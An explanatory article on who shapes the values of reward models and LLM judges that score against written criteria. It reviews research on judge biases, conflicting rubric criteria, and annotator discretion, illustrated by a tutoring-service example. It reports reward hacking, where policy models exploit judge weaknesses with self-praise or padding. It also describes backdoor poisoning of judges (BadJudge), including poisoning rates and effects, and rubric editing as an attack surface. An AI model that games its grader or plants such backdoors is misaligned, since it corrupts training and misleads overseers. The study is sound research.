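# Who Controls the Values of a Reward Model That Takes Natural-Language Criteria

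## What is a reward model that takes written criteria?

A reward model scores another model's outputs so that training or selection can favour the high-scoring ones. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on reward models because a program cannot easily check much of what people want from a chatbot, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal tactful. Paying people to grade every reply in a training run would cost too much, so the reward model grades them instead. Training then makes the model more likely to produce replies that score highly.

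Each of the first reward models for chatbots scored answers by a single standard, which training had fixed in its weights (the numbers a model learns). Many newer ones take their standard from a text. For example, someone writes "prefer short replies", and a language model scores replies by that criterion. A language model that reads criteria and returns a score or preference is called a judge. A criterion is one written statement of what the judge should reward or penalise (research papers also say "principle" or "rubric item"), and a rubric is the whole set of criteria that a judge receives, with any weights or priorities. Written criteria make the values behind a model's training easier to inspect and much easier to change. They also raise the question of who gets to write them, edit them and decide what they mean.

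### How a score becomes behaviour

The model in training is the policy model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for the company's customers, describes the usual loop. For each prompt in a dataset the system samples several answers, scores each one, and adjusts the policy model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then it repeats. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the goal of such training as

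$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy model. The second term penalizes the policy model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually its own starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training can push the policy model into odd text that the reward model scores too highly. The reward determines which responses training favors, so a great deal depends on where $r$ comes from.

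In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable, it comes from labelled pairs. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. The reward model then learns to give the winner the higher score, typically by minimising a loss that Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, set out as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_{\mathrm{win}}) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{lose}})\right)\right]$$

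The function $\sigma$ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero predicts an even split among annotators, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88% of them would choose the higher-scoring response.

These labels record which response was preferred, but not why. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) argues that the reward model has to infer the reason and may infer a wrong one, such as that longer answers are better. The paper also argues that no single ranking can suit everybody. A customer-service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail, so the same two responses to the same prompt should be ranked in the opposite order. If a reward model has a fixed preference, a company normally has to collect new labels and retrain it to change the ranking.

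A reward model that takes written criteria is a scoring function $S(P, Q, X)$, which takes a criterion $P$, a prompt $Q$ and a response $X$ and returns a number for how well $X$ satisfies $P$. A fixed reward model computes only $S(Q, X)$. Its criteria are implicit in the annotators' judgments, and nobody can edit them after the labelling ends.

### A tutoring service

Suppose an online tutoring service uses a judge to score replies to pupils. For each pupil's message, the service samples several replies from a model, sends the one with the highest score, and later uses the scores to train the model. The company running the service is the operator, the party that deploys the judge and sets the limits on its use. The operator requires that replies lead pupils to the answer without giving it to them. Teachers may add their own criteria.

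A pupil is stuck on the equation 3x + 5 = 20. Reply A is "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 5?" Reply B is "Subtract 5 from both sides, which leaves 3x = 15. What would you do next?" Neither reveals that x is 5, so both meet the operator's requirement. If the teacher has added the criterion "Leave every step of the working to the pupil," the judge ranks Reply A higher. If the teacher changes the criterion to "Show one step of the working, then ask for the next," the same judge ranks Reply B higher, even though the pupil's message and the two replies haven't changed.

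Both criteria reflect reasonable views of teaching, and a teacher of nervous beginners might well prefer the second. But over thousands of such comparisons, the first would produce a tutor that mostly asks questions, while the second would produce one that demonstrates. If the service trains one shared model, the resulting tutor will also teach some pupils whose teachers wrote neither criterion.

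### When the values enter

Reward modelling adopted written criteria in stages, with the criteria entering later in the process each time. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, used them to replace human labels for harmlessness. The team showed a language model a conversation, two candidate responses and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The model's probabilities for the two responses became the label. The team produced 182,831 comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained an ordinary reward model on the combined data.

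The values entered at the labelling stage, as principles written in plain English, and training then fixed them in the reward model. The finished model took only a prompt and a response as input, without the principles. With too much training, the policy models became overly harsh or padded their replies with stock reassurance. The team tried rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction, which seemed to help, but in this design a rewritten principle can affect the reward only through new labels and a retrained reward model. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen the principles ad hoc for research, and thought a wider set of stakeholders should redo them.

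In SALMON, Sun and colleagues moved the principles into the reward model's input. During the policy model's training, the reward model received the prompt, the response and three principles sampled from a list. In early runs, the team noticed that the policy model was earning reward by giving vague high-level advice, praising its own answers and adding needless lessons. They added a principle against each behavior to the input and kept the same reward model. Whoever ran the training could now change the values partway through by writing new principles.

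The reward model's developers still kept some influence. Its training examples often combined several principles, some deliberately negated, and the label for each example followed whichever principle separated the two responses most sharply. The developers thus trained into the model a policy for weighing competing criteria, which someone who later supplied new principles would not see written anywhere.

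*RewardAnything* describes a reward model that takes any written criterion as input. Yu and colleagues wanted the model to follow principles it had not seen in training, including combinations with stated priorities, and they used one such text as the only source of reward for a policy model. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which the reward model receives a single principle and outputs only a yes or no for whether a response satisfies it.

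Much current work goes further and gives each prompt its own rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions this way. Their best variant beat training on a judge's direct overall ratings by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, though by only 7% on a set of hard science questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form of the arithmetic. A judge returns $g_k = 1$ if criterion $k$ holds for the response and 0 if it does not. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, negative for things the response should avoid, and the reward is

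$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1.

In the tutoring service, the operator might split its requirement into two criteria, "The reply addresses the pupil's difficulty", with weight 2, and "The reply states the final answer", with weight −5. The teacher's criterion has weight 3. Under the teacher's first wording, Reply A addresses the difficulty, meets the teacher's criterion and doesn't state the final answer, so it scores (2 + 3 + 5) / 10 = 1.0. Reply B fails only the teacher's criterion and scores 0.7. Under the second wording, Reply A scores 0.7 and Reply B scores 1.0.

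The weights matter as much as the wording. Suppose the teacher asks for "the complete working" and a third reply supplies it, ending in x = 5. If the teacher's criterion has a weight of 3, this reply scores 0.5 and loses to Reply B's 0.7. Once the weight passes 5, the third reply wins. Because the score is a weighted sum, anyone who can set a large enough weight on a conflicting criterion can override the operator's ban on giving answers.

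Rubrics for single prompts also need many authors. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 dialogues. They call the cost of such expert work prohibitive and describe a rapid move to rubrics written by language models, sometimes while the policy model is still in training. Shan and Shao picture a constitution as a general distribution over possible criteria, and the rubric for one prompt as what that distribution yields once the prompt is known. The tutoring company could then write one sentence about not giving answers and have another model turn it into criteria for each equation. That model would be the criterion author, the party that writes a given criterion.

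According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that a program cannot easily check. Instead, the policy model itself scores responses using rubric-guided data, and training improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and requires little human annotation. Because the same weights produce the responses and interpret the criteria, the model's reading of a criterion can shift during training even if nobody changes the text.

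### Customers who write the reward

OpenAI turned the idea into a commercial product. Its graders score a model's output between 0 and 1, and for one type of grader the customer writes the prompt for a judge model. OpenAI told customers that the grader "encodes whatever you care about" and that the fine-tuned model would reflect those priorities. Its worked example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional firm's security policy. The customer's prompt describes what earns each score, from 1.0 (fully in line with the policy and factually correct) through 0.5 (partly correct, but missing key details or speculating) down to 0. GPT-4o assigns this score, which makes up half the reward. The other half comes from an exact match on a short verdict field.

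The customer had only partial control. OpenAI's technical guide, *Graders*, lists nine models that could serve as the judge, all made by OpenAI. The company also screened training data for safety before a job could run. In the worked example, the platform inserts the policy model's answer at the end of the grading prompt, so the judge receives the customer's criteria and the answer in one message.

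OpenAI is retiring the product. Its *Deprecations* page scheduled the company's evaluation platform, including the platform's graders, to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and to inactive ones in July, and it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Even those customers may have little left to use, because the guide allows reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, which OpenAI had listed for shutdown on 23 October, and all nine permitted judges have retirement dates no later than 14 January 2027. A customer can take a grading prompt to another provider, but a different judge will apply it, and the same words may produce different scores.

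### Five parties with a hand in the result

Five parties can affect what the policy model ends up learning. Each has its grip on a different part of $S(P, Q, X)$.

| Party | What it can alter | In the tutoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Judge developer | The function S: how the judge reads a word, weighs criteria and scores where they are silent | A judge with a leaning towards fuller explanations may favour Reply B under a vague criterion such as "be helpful" |
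| Operator | The choice of judge, the base criteria in P, the weights, and what others may add | The company forbids giving the answer and lets teachers add criteria |
| User | Further criteria in P, within the operator's limits | A teacher asks for one step of working |
| Author of the judged text | The content of X, including any words in it that resemble criteria | A reply quotes a worksheet, and the worksheet's author gets a sentence in front of the judge |
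| Policy model | The responses that training samples, and so the X that the judge keeps meeting | The tutor comes to favour phrasings that score well, whether or not they help pupils |

One organisation can hold several of these positions. DeepSeek is both judge developer and operator in its own training runs, whereas under OpenAI's scheme the customer was the operator and OpenAI the judge developer. Pupils fit the table less neatly because they write Q, but their words can also appear in X when a reply quotes them. During training, the policy model is normally also the author of the judged text. The two differ when a response contains borrowed material or when the judge scores something a person wrote.

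The conflict between the operator and the user is the most visible because both write into P. Some systems settle it with an instruction hierarchy, an order of authority among sources of instructions. The policy model's influence is harder to see because nobody has to intend it. Training makes high-scoring wordings more common, including those that score well only because of a weakness in the judge. OpenAI warned its customers about this, calling it "grader hacking", and advised them to compare the judge's scores with those of human experts. A policy model that exploits such a weakness will get high scores from the judge but low scores from the experts.

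## How far do the written criteria govern the scores?

The tutoring example assumed a judge that applies its criteria exactly. Real judges have biases from training, so their scores depend on those biases as well as on the written criteria. The more the criteria affect the scores, the more control whoever writes them has. The judge's developer has the remaining control, shared in some cases with outsiders who have tampered with the training data.

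A judge can misinterpret a criterion. For example, a teacher writes "Show one step of the working", and the judge passes a reply that shows two. A judge can also interpret a criterion correctly but give it too little weight. It may identify that only Reply A leaves all the working to the pupil, yet rank Reply B first because it is fuller. Or the judge may interpret the criterion according to a default learned in training. If a teacher writes "Be encouraging" and means that the tutor should offer harder problems, a judge may reward praise instead. The teacher can correct a misinterpretation with clearer wording, and underweighting by stating the criterion's priority. A default is harder to correct because the teacher may not know that it exists.

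*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on language models as judges, cites evidence of three failures. Judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance, and give criteria unequal importance. Most experiments record only that a judge chose the wrong response, so which failure an experiment can detect depends on its design.

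### Training a judge to follow new criteria

The most direct evidence that written criteria steer scores comes from RewardAnything, a judge that Yu and colleagues trained to follow principles it had not seen. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set 50 aside for testing. For each pair of principle and prompt, several language models wrote responses that tried to follow the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored every response from 1 to 5 and ranked the set. An algorithm merged their judgments into a consensus by finding the longest ordering in which enough of these four models, for example three, supported every pairwise preference.

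The other 150 principles produced about 4,000 training examples. RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and writes out its reasoning before it scores and ranks the responses. In training, 85% of its reward came from matching the consensus and 15% from well-formed output. Larger mistakes reduced the reward more, so swapping a response that deserved a 5 with one that deserved a 2 was penalized more than swapping a 2 with a 1.

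RABench, the team's benchmark, contains 1,002 rankings for the 50 held-out principles. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the benchmark's response pairs correctly. Qwen3-8B without the extra training scored 71.3%, and GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, though GPT-4.1 had also helped set the correct answers. Two people checked each ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. This removes gross errors but leaves the four models' consensus as the standard. If all four share a default, such as a narrow reading of "encouraging", RABench will mostly count it as correct.

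Part of RewardAnything's 81.9% accuracy probably has little to do with the written criteria. FsfairX, a conventional reward model with fixed preferences, scored 71.4%, perhaps because models that write better responses also follow most principles better. A cleaner test removed the principles from both training and testing. RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 67.4%, so by that comparison the principles add about 14 points. The training method had a larger effect. Accuracy fell to 62.3% when the team trained the judge to imitate the consensus evaluations directly, without a reward for relative accuracy, even though it still received the principles.

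RABench's overall accuracy cannot distinguish misunderstanding a criterion from underweighting it, but another of the team's experiments comes closer to doing so. The hard part of RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, pairs a correct, concise response with a wrong one that has more detail and formatting. RewardAnything scored 82.5% when the principle was to judge on correctness alone, and 81.6% when it was to consider length only if correctness was equal. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance, and Yu and colleagues concluded that unclear priorities allow the biases of conventional reward models to return.

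A judge that preferred the long, wrong answer may simply have been following that principle, which also described the worst responses as "short and concise". A simpler principle is better evidence for the team's point. "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" sometimes produced worse results than "Good responses are preferred", apparently because it named two goals without a way to choose between them.

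The written criteria can also influence a policy model trained on the scores. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts, with all of the reward coming from RewardAnything applying a single principle. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and not refuse safe requests. The trained model mistakenly refused slightly less often than the original and turned more of its necessary refusals into constructive replies.

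### Principles that a judge writes for itself

Criteria help only if they are good. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges that used no principles, principles they generated themselves, or filtered principles. The two test sets were Chat Hard, which contains difficult comparisons between chat replies, and IFEval, which tests whether replies follow checkable instructions. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

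| Judge | Test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles made almost no difference in three of the four rows; in the fourth, Gemma gained 4.9 points on Chat Hard. Filtered principles helped in every row, by 1.2 to 8.9 points. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times per example, and the team kept the principles whose scores agreed with the known right answer. Some of those principles may have suited only the example at hand, so the gains probably overstate what an operator could achieve by careful writing. The experiment shows that the content of a principle matters, but a wrong score in the experiment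 could come from any of the three failures.

The team then trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge that writes its own principles for each prompt before scoring. Its training reward is 1 when its scores put the labelled best response first and −1 otherwise. An operator can read the principles, but training favoured those that led to agreement with the judge developer's labels. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a later judge for long AI-agent tasks that can revise the rubrics it is given, so it may not apply the operator's rubrics as written.

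### One criterion at a time

The simplest way to check whether a judge misunderstands a criterion is to ask it whether a response meets that criterion alone. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,486 such judgments from existing tests of instruction following. The judge has no other criteria to weigh, so most errors should come from misreading the criterion or checking the response incorrectly. The judge could still be swayed by how good the response looks overall.

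On the 2,034 easier cases, GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) scored 84.4% in balanced accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%. On the 1,452 hard cases, it scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, both close to chance. GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%, and o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, 84.8%.

The hard cases are a biased sample by design, because they are the ones on which four strong judges twice failed to agree. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often these models misread ordinary criteria. o3's score is also inflated because o3, along with DeepSeek-R1, helped settle the labels. On a sample of 160 cases from both sets, the labels matched human annotators' verdicts 85% of the time, so the benchmark can't meaningfully measure scores much above the mid-80s. Within those limits, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro shows how much an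 operator's choice of judge can change the effect of the same written criteria.

Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when they evaluated criteria one at a time than when they evaluated a whole checklist together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion for the same response changes with the other criteria in the list. In the tutoring service, a teacher's new criterion could change how the judge applies the company's ban on giving answers, even if it doesn't mention the ban or change its weight.

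### When values and style pull apart

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a description of a person can override a judge's own preferences. They built 288 user profiles by combining values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with preferences about a reply's length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies that took opposite stances on questions such as the importance of family, then rewrote them in different styles. This produced 165,888 comparisons. The judges were GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two conventional reward models from the Skywork series.

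Without a profile, all six models favoured replies that gave God little importance and showed little national pride. Most also preferred longer, colder and more difficult prose, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise replies. A full profile, with about 200 statements of values and four of style, raised the best model's accuracy to about 75%. With only the relevant statements, the best models exceeded 99%, partly because the team had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under the same condition. Still, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain a strong judge's errors, since the judge could apply the right statement when given it alone but often failed to when given some 200 others with it.

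Ghate and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, without telling the models which mattered more. The models chose style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 47 points for one of the Skywork models. The models still favored style when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the length of the values list did not cause the preference.

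This is the clearest measurement of relative weight in any of these experiments, but the judges did not disobey the profile, because it set no priority. Accuracy improved when the prompt stated the correct order of importance. None of the six judges is a leading model by the standards of late 2026, but newer models also supply priorities that the criteria leave out. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that when criteria conflicted and no trade-off was stated, GPT-6.1-sol left its deciding premise unstated in 29.8% of cases.

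Conventional reward models show what a default looks like when text has almost no influence on it. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024, to score possible answers to American opinion-survey questions. Elle converted each model's scores into a distribution of opinions and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models varied in how closely they matched people in general, but the ranking of groups by closeness of match tended to be similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

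Elle then added text that described a person from a particular group or told the model to answer as one. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the added text. Nobody had trained these seven models to follow criteria, so the result shows their default leaning, not how well judges such as RewardAnything follow criteria. The direction of that leaning is also hard to reconcile with the secular, liberal one that Ghate and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, questions and populations, so both may be right. If so, an operator who switches judges may also change the political leaning of the scores.

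### Turning the scale upside down

Some defaults have nothing to do with values. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that reverses the numbers on a scale but keeps the descriptions in order, so "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent". A reversed score $s^{r}$ converts back to the usual scale as $6 - s^{r}$. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same converted score either way.

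Judges also disagree with themselves when they apply an unchanged rubric twice. To allow for that, the team calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\mathrm{floor}} - A_{\mathrm{flip}}$$

where $A_{\mathrm{floor}}$ is the share of scores that stay the same in a second run with the usual rubric, and $A_{\mathrm{flip}}$ is the share that stay the same after reversal and conversion. On SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B repeated 97.7% of its scores under the usual rubric but matched only 80.8% after reversal, so $\Delta$ is 0.169. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 kept about as many scores after reversal, 81.9%, but it repeated only 86.2% to begin with. Its $\Delta$ is just 0.042.

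The team ran seven judges (Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120B, two Qwen3.5 models, gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4) on five benchmarks. In 30 of the 35 combinations, $\Delta$ exceeded 0.02, the team's tolerance for ordinary inconsistency. Newer and larger models also had this problem. For gpt-5.4, $\Delta$ ranged from zero on one benchmark to 0.155 on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. The larger Qwen3.5 model did worse than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks.

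The most likely cause is a trained default of giving good work high numbers. But an inverted scale is also an unusual instruction, and the judge may have misinterpreted it. The test results are consistent with either explanation. The test also counts a one-point shift as a disagreement, so many of the changes may be small.

Six of the seven judges were steadier on SummEval when they checked a summary's facts against the source than when they judged its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges apply criteria more steadily when they can compare the response with something external. As a partial remedy for an operator who cannot write every criterion to allow such a comparison, they propose scoring each response on both scales and averaging the results. This improved agreement with the correct answers in 17 of 21 comparisons but doubled the number of scores needed.

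### Strong judges and their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests the most capable judges of any controlled comparison of this kind. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

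A rubric did not remove the bias. The judges favoured their own answers both when given five criteria (accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness) and when ranking answers to a random 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. However, the instructions allowed a judge to depart from its own rubric scores when ranking, and the criteria are so general that a competent judge would probably consider them anyway. More specific criteria, or a ranking computed directly from the scores, might have done more to reduce the bias. The experiment still shows that strong models from 2026 have a default bias that persisted when sensible criteria were added.

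One plausible source of the bias is that the model has the same misinformation when it writes and when it judges. A model that has learned something false about a drug will repeat it in its answer and then, as judge, rate the answer accurate. This matters when the policy model scores its own responses during training, as DeepSeek-V4 does. The judge can't use an accuracy criterion to penalise an error that it shares, however well the criterion is worded.

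A judge can score well on a benchmark and still have such leanings, or pick up new ones from the written criteria. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that editing a rubric can shift a judge's preferences on one kind of case while the judge still passes its benchmark.

### Influence through the training data

Outsiders can also plant a bias in the judge's weights by tampering with its training data. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies these backdoors, which train the judge to give high scores to responses that contain a signal the attacker has chosen. An effective backdoor leaves other scores mostly unchanged, so ordinary testing may not reveal it.

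Poisoning 1% of the training data gave the attacker's model three times the score it deserved. Attackers with less access had less effect. One who could only plant text on websites, hoping a developer would collect it, raised the score by 20%, while one with full control of the training data raised it from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. In a separate test with 10% of the data poisoned, a judge that screened prompts for toxic content let through more than 80% of the toxic ones.

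The main experiments used a small judge, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and an attacker who also controlled the model under evaluation. They do not show that the same attack would get past a leading laboratory's data checks, but they add a sixth party who can affect the result: anyone who contributes to the judge's training data. That person's influence can outlast any particular rubric, because rewriting the criteria does not change the judge's weights. The tests described above would probably miss this influence, since their responses would not contain the signal.

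Tong and colleagues found that averaging the weights of separately trained judges reduced the attack's success to nearly zero and preserved the judge's ordinary performance. Only someone who holds the weights can do this, so an operator who rents a judge through an online service, as OpenAI's grading customers did, has to rely on the judge's developer.

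## Who decides when criteria conflict or leave a gap?

A judge can read every criterion correctly and still have no basis for choosing a winner. Suppose the tutoring company wants replies to be brief and encouraging, and the judge has to compare a brief reply with an encouraging one. The criteria don't specify how much encouragement justifies a longer reply, so naming a winner requires a further premise, such as "brevity matters more". *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* uses the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner that the rubric does not determine, without stating the extra premise. The term describes the verdict, not the judge's inner workings. When this happens, the company may never learn that the judge filled in a value on its behalf.

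### Testing whether a rubric determines a winner

To check whether a rubric determines a winner, write +1 for each criterion on which Reply A does better, −1 for each on which Reply B does better, and 0 where they are equal. Call this list $x$. The weights $w$ are never negative and add up to 1, so the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is the gap between the two replies' total scores. A rubric that leaves the weights open permits many values of $w$. If $W$ is the set of all permitted weights, the gap can fall anywhere in the interval

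$$\left[\;\min_{w \in W} w \cdot x,\;\; \max_{w \in W} w \cdot x\;\right]$$

If the whole interval lies above zero, Reply A wins under any permitted weights. If the whole interval lies below zero, Reply B wins. If the interval includes zero, the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

In the example of the pupil stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, Reply A only asks a question, while Reply B shows that subtracting 5 leaves 3x = 15. Suppose the rubric has four criteria: leave the working to the pupil, use a single sentence, name the operation, and show the resulting equation. Reply A meets the first two and Reply B the last two, so $x = (+1, +1, -1, -1)$. The company has said only that every criterion must have a weight of at least 0.1.

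Let $s$ be the combined weight of the first two criteria. The gap is then $s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1$. Since $s$ can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the gap can be anything from −0.6 to +0.6, so this range of weights doesn't determine a winner.

If someone adds the premise that the first two criteria carry at least 60% of the weight, the minimum gap rises to +0.2 and Reply A wins. If someone instead gives the last two criteria at least 60%, the gap ranges from −0.6 to −0.2 and Reply B wins. Both premises are compatible with the company's rubric, so whoever adds one has made the value choice.

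Equal weights are a premise too, so they aren't neutral. In this example they produce an exact tie. If three criteria favoured Reply A and one favoured Reply B, equal weights would give Reply A a lead of 0.5, but the company's minimum of 0.1 per criterion would still allow the lone criterion a weight of 0.7, which would make Reply B win. Equal weights also give influence to whoever divides up the criteria. The rubric above splits "demonstrate the next step" into naming the operation and showing the equation, so demonstration counts twice.

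Unlike a conflict between criteria, a gap can't be resolved by changing their weights. If two replies do equally well on every criterion, they tie under any choice of weights, so somebody has to add a criterion or accept the tie.

### Judges that pick a winner anyway

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* introduces TradeoffBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges recognise such cases. Its tasks are simple, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. A program checks each answer, so $x$ is known exactly. Of the 4,200 answer pairs, 2,566 have one answer that is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, 289 are equal on every criterion, and 1,345 are conflicts.

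In the main test, six open-weight judges received only a list of which answer did better on each criterion, without the answers or the criteria's names. Under the prompt's rules, they could pick a winner only if no criterion favoured the other answer, and had to return "underdetermined" for every conflict. They were not allowed to use weights, priorities or majority voting. Without reasoning, all six judges got every non-conflict right. On the conflicts, they picked unsupported winners between 9% of the time (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% of the time (GLM-4-9B). They had no text to misread, so the errors must come from how they combined the criteria.

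These judges were breaking an explicit instruction that most rubrics don't contain. Without that instruction, when asked only which answer was better overall and allowed to call a tie, the six judges picked a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts tested this way.

The researchers also swapped the two answers in the main test to see how often the judges would still pick the same one. The six judges did so 577 times in total, and every time they picked the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned that majority rule. Many other picks depended on position. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer was labelled A, in both orders, on 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. In those cases the layout of the prompt decided the pick, rather than anyone's values.

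### Why better reasoning cannot supply the missing premise

Reasoning almost eliminated the rule-breaking. The researchers tested three models with reasoning switched on (Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and Qwen3.8-27B) on every possible combination of results for five criteria. The models picked an unsupported winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. They also got all 3,402 non-conflict judgments right, so they weren't simply declining to choose. In one of the two errors, EXAONE-4.0-32B identified a four-to-one conflict but still picked the majority's winner.

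A judge that returns "underdetermined" has followed the rule, but the operator still has no winner. Better reasoning can find the interval more reliably, but the set of permitted weights is an input to the calculation, so reasoning cannot work out from the rubric alone whether this company cares more about single sentences or worked steps. The judge could look for other evidence, for instance by guessing what a tutoring company would probably want. The guess might well be right, but it would still be a premise that the company did not write, and the company can correct it only if the judge states it.

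When criteria conflicted, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol often picked a winner without stating a premise that would justify the pick. The researchers gave it the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders, for 400 presentations. Under the explicit rule, it declined to pick a winner every time. They then removed the rule and asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall verdict. The model had room to explain and could still answer "underdetermined". It picked a winner in 176 presentations, and in 119 of them (29.8% of the 400) it stated no premise that would justify the pick. Its own comparisons showed a conflict in all 400 presentations, so it had not overlooked the conflicts. In 52 of the 119, it gave no explanation at all.

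The judge picked a winner much more often when one answer won on more criteria. It picked one in 5% of one-against-one conflicts, 66% of two-against-one conflicts and 96% of four-against-one conflicts. When there was a majority and it picked a winner, it always picked the answer that won on more criteria. When it stated a premise, the premise was usually that it was counting criteria. An author could therefore sway such a judge by splitting one concern into several criteria, without mentioning a weight.

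These tasks are artificial, and the version without the rule also changed the output format, which may account for part of the difference. In a test on real conversations, GPT-6.1-sol disclosed its trade-offs more often but made them almost as often. The test used 73 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. All four had agreed about every criterion on the selected pairs. Without a trade-off rule, the model reported 37 conflicts and picked a winner in 36 of them, but it stated its premise in 29.

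All four people agreed that the criteria conflicted for 23 of the pairs from these conversations. Even under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations of those pairs, because it read the criteria as not conflicting. An operator can forbid unstated trade-offs, but the judge can still decide the outcome by how it interprets a single criterion.

### The same latitude in human labels

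People who label training data have always had to fill such gaps. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges, who must also apply broad principles that conflict. They examined two public datasets of human preferences about safety, Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty".

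The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it (a consensus), or no principle favoured either response. Annotators have no discretion when there is a consensus, but complete discretion when no principle favours either response, because no principle can then explain their choice.

To find out how annotators resolved the conflicts, the team counted how often an annotator sided with principle $c$ when it opposed principle $c'$. They then gave each principle a priority score $v_c$, much like a chess rating, chosen to make

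$$\Pr(\text{annotator sides with } c \text{ over } c') \approx \sigma(v_c - v_{c'})$$

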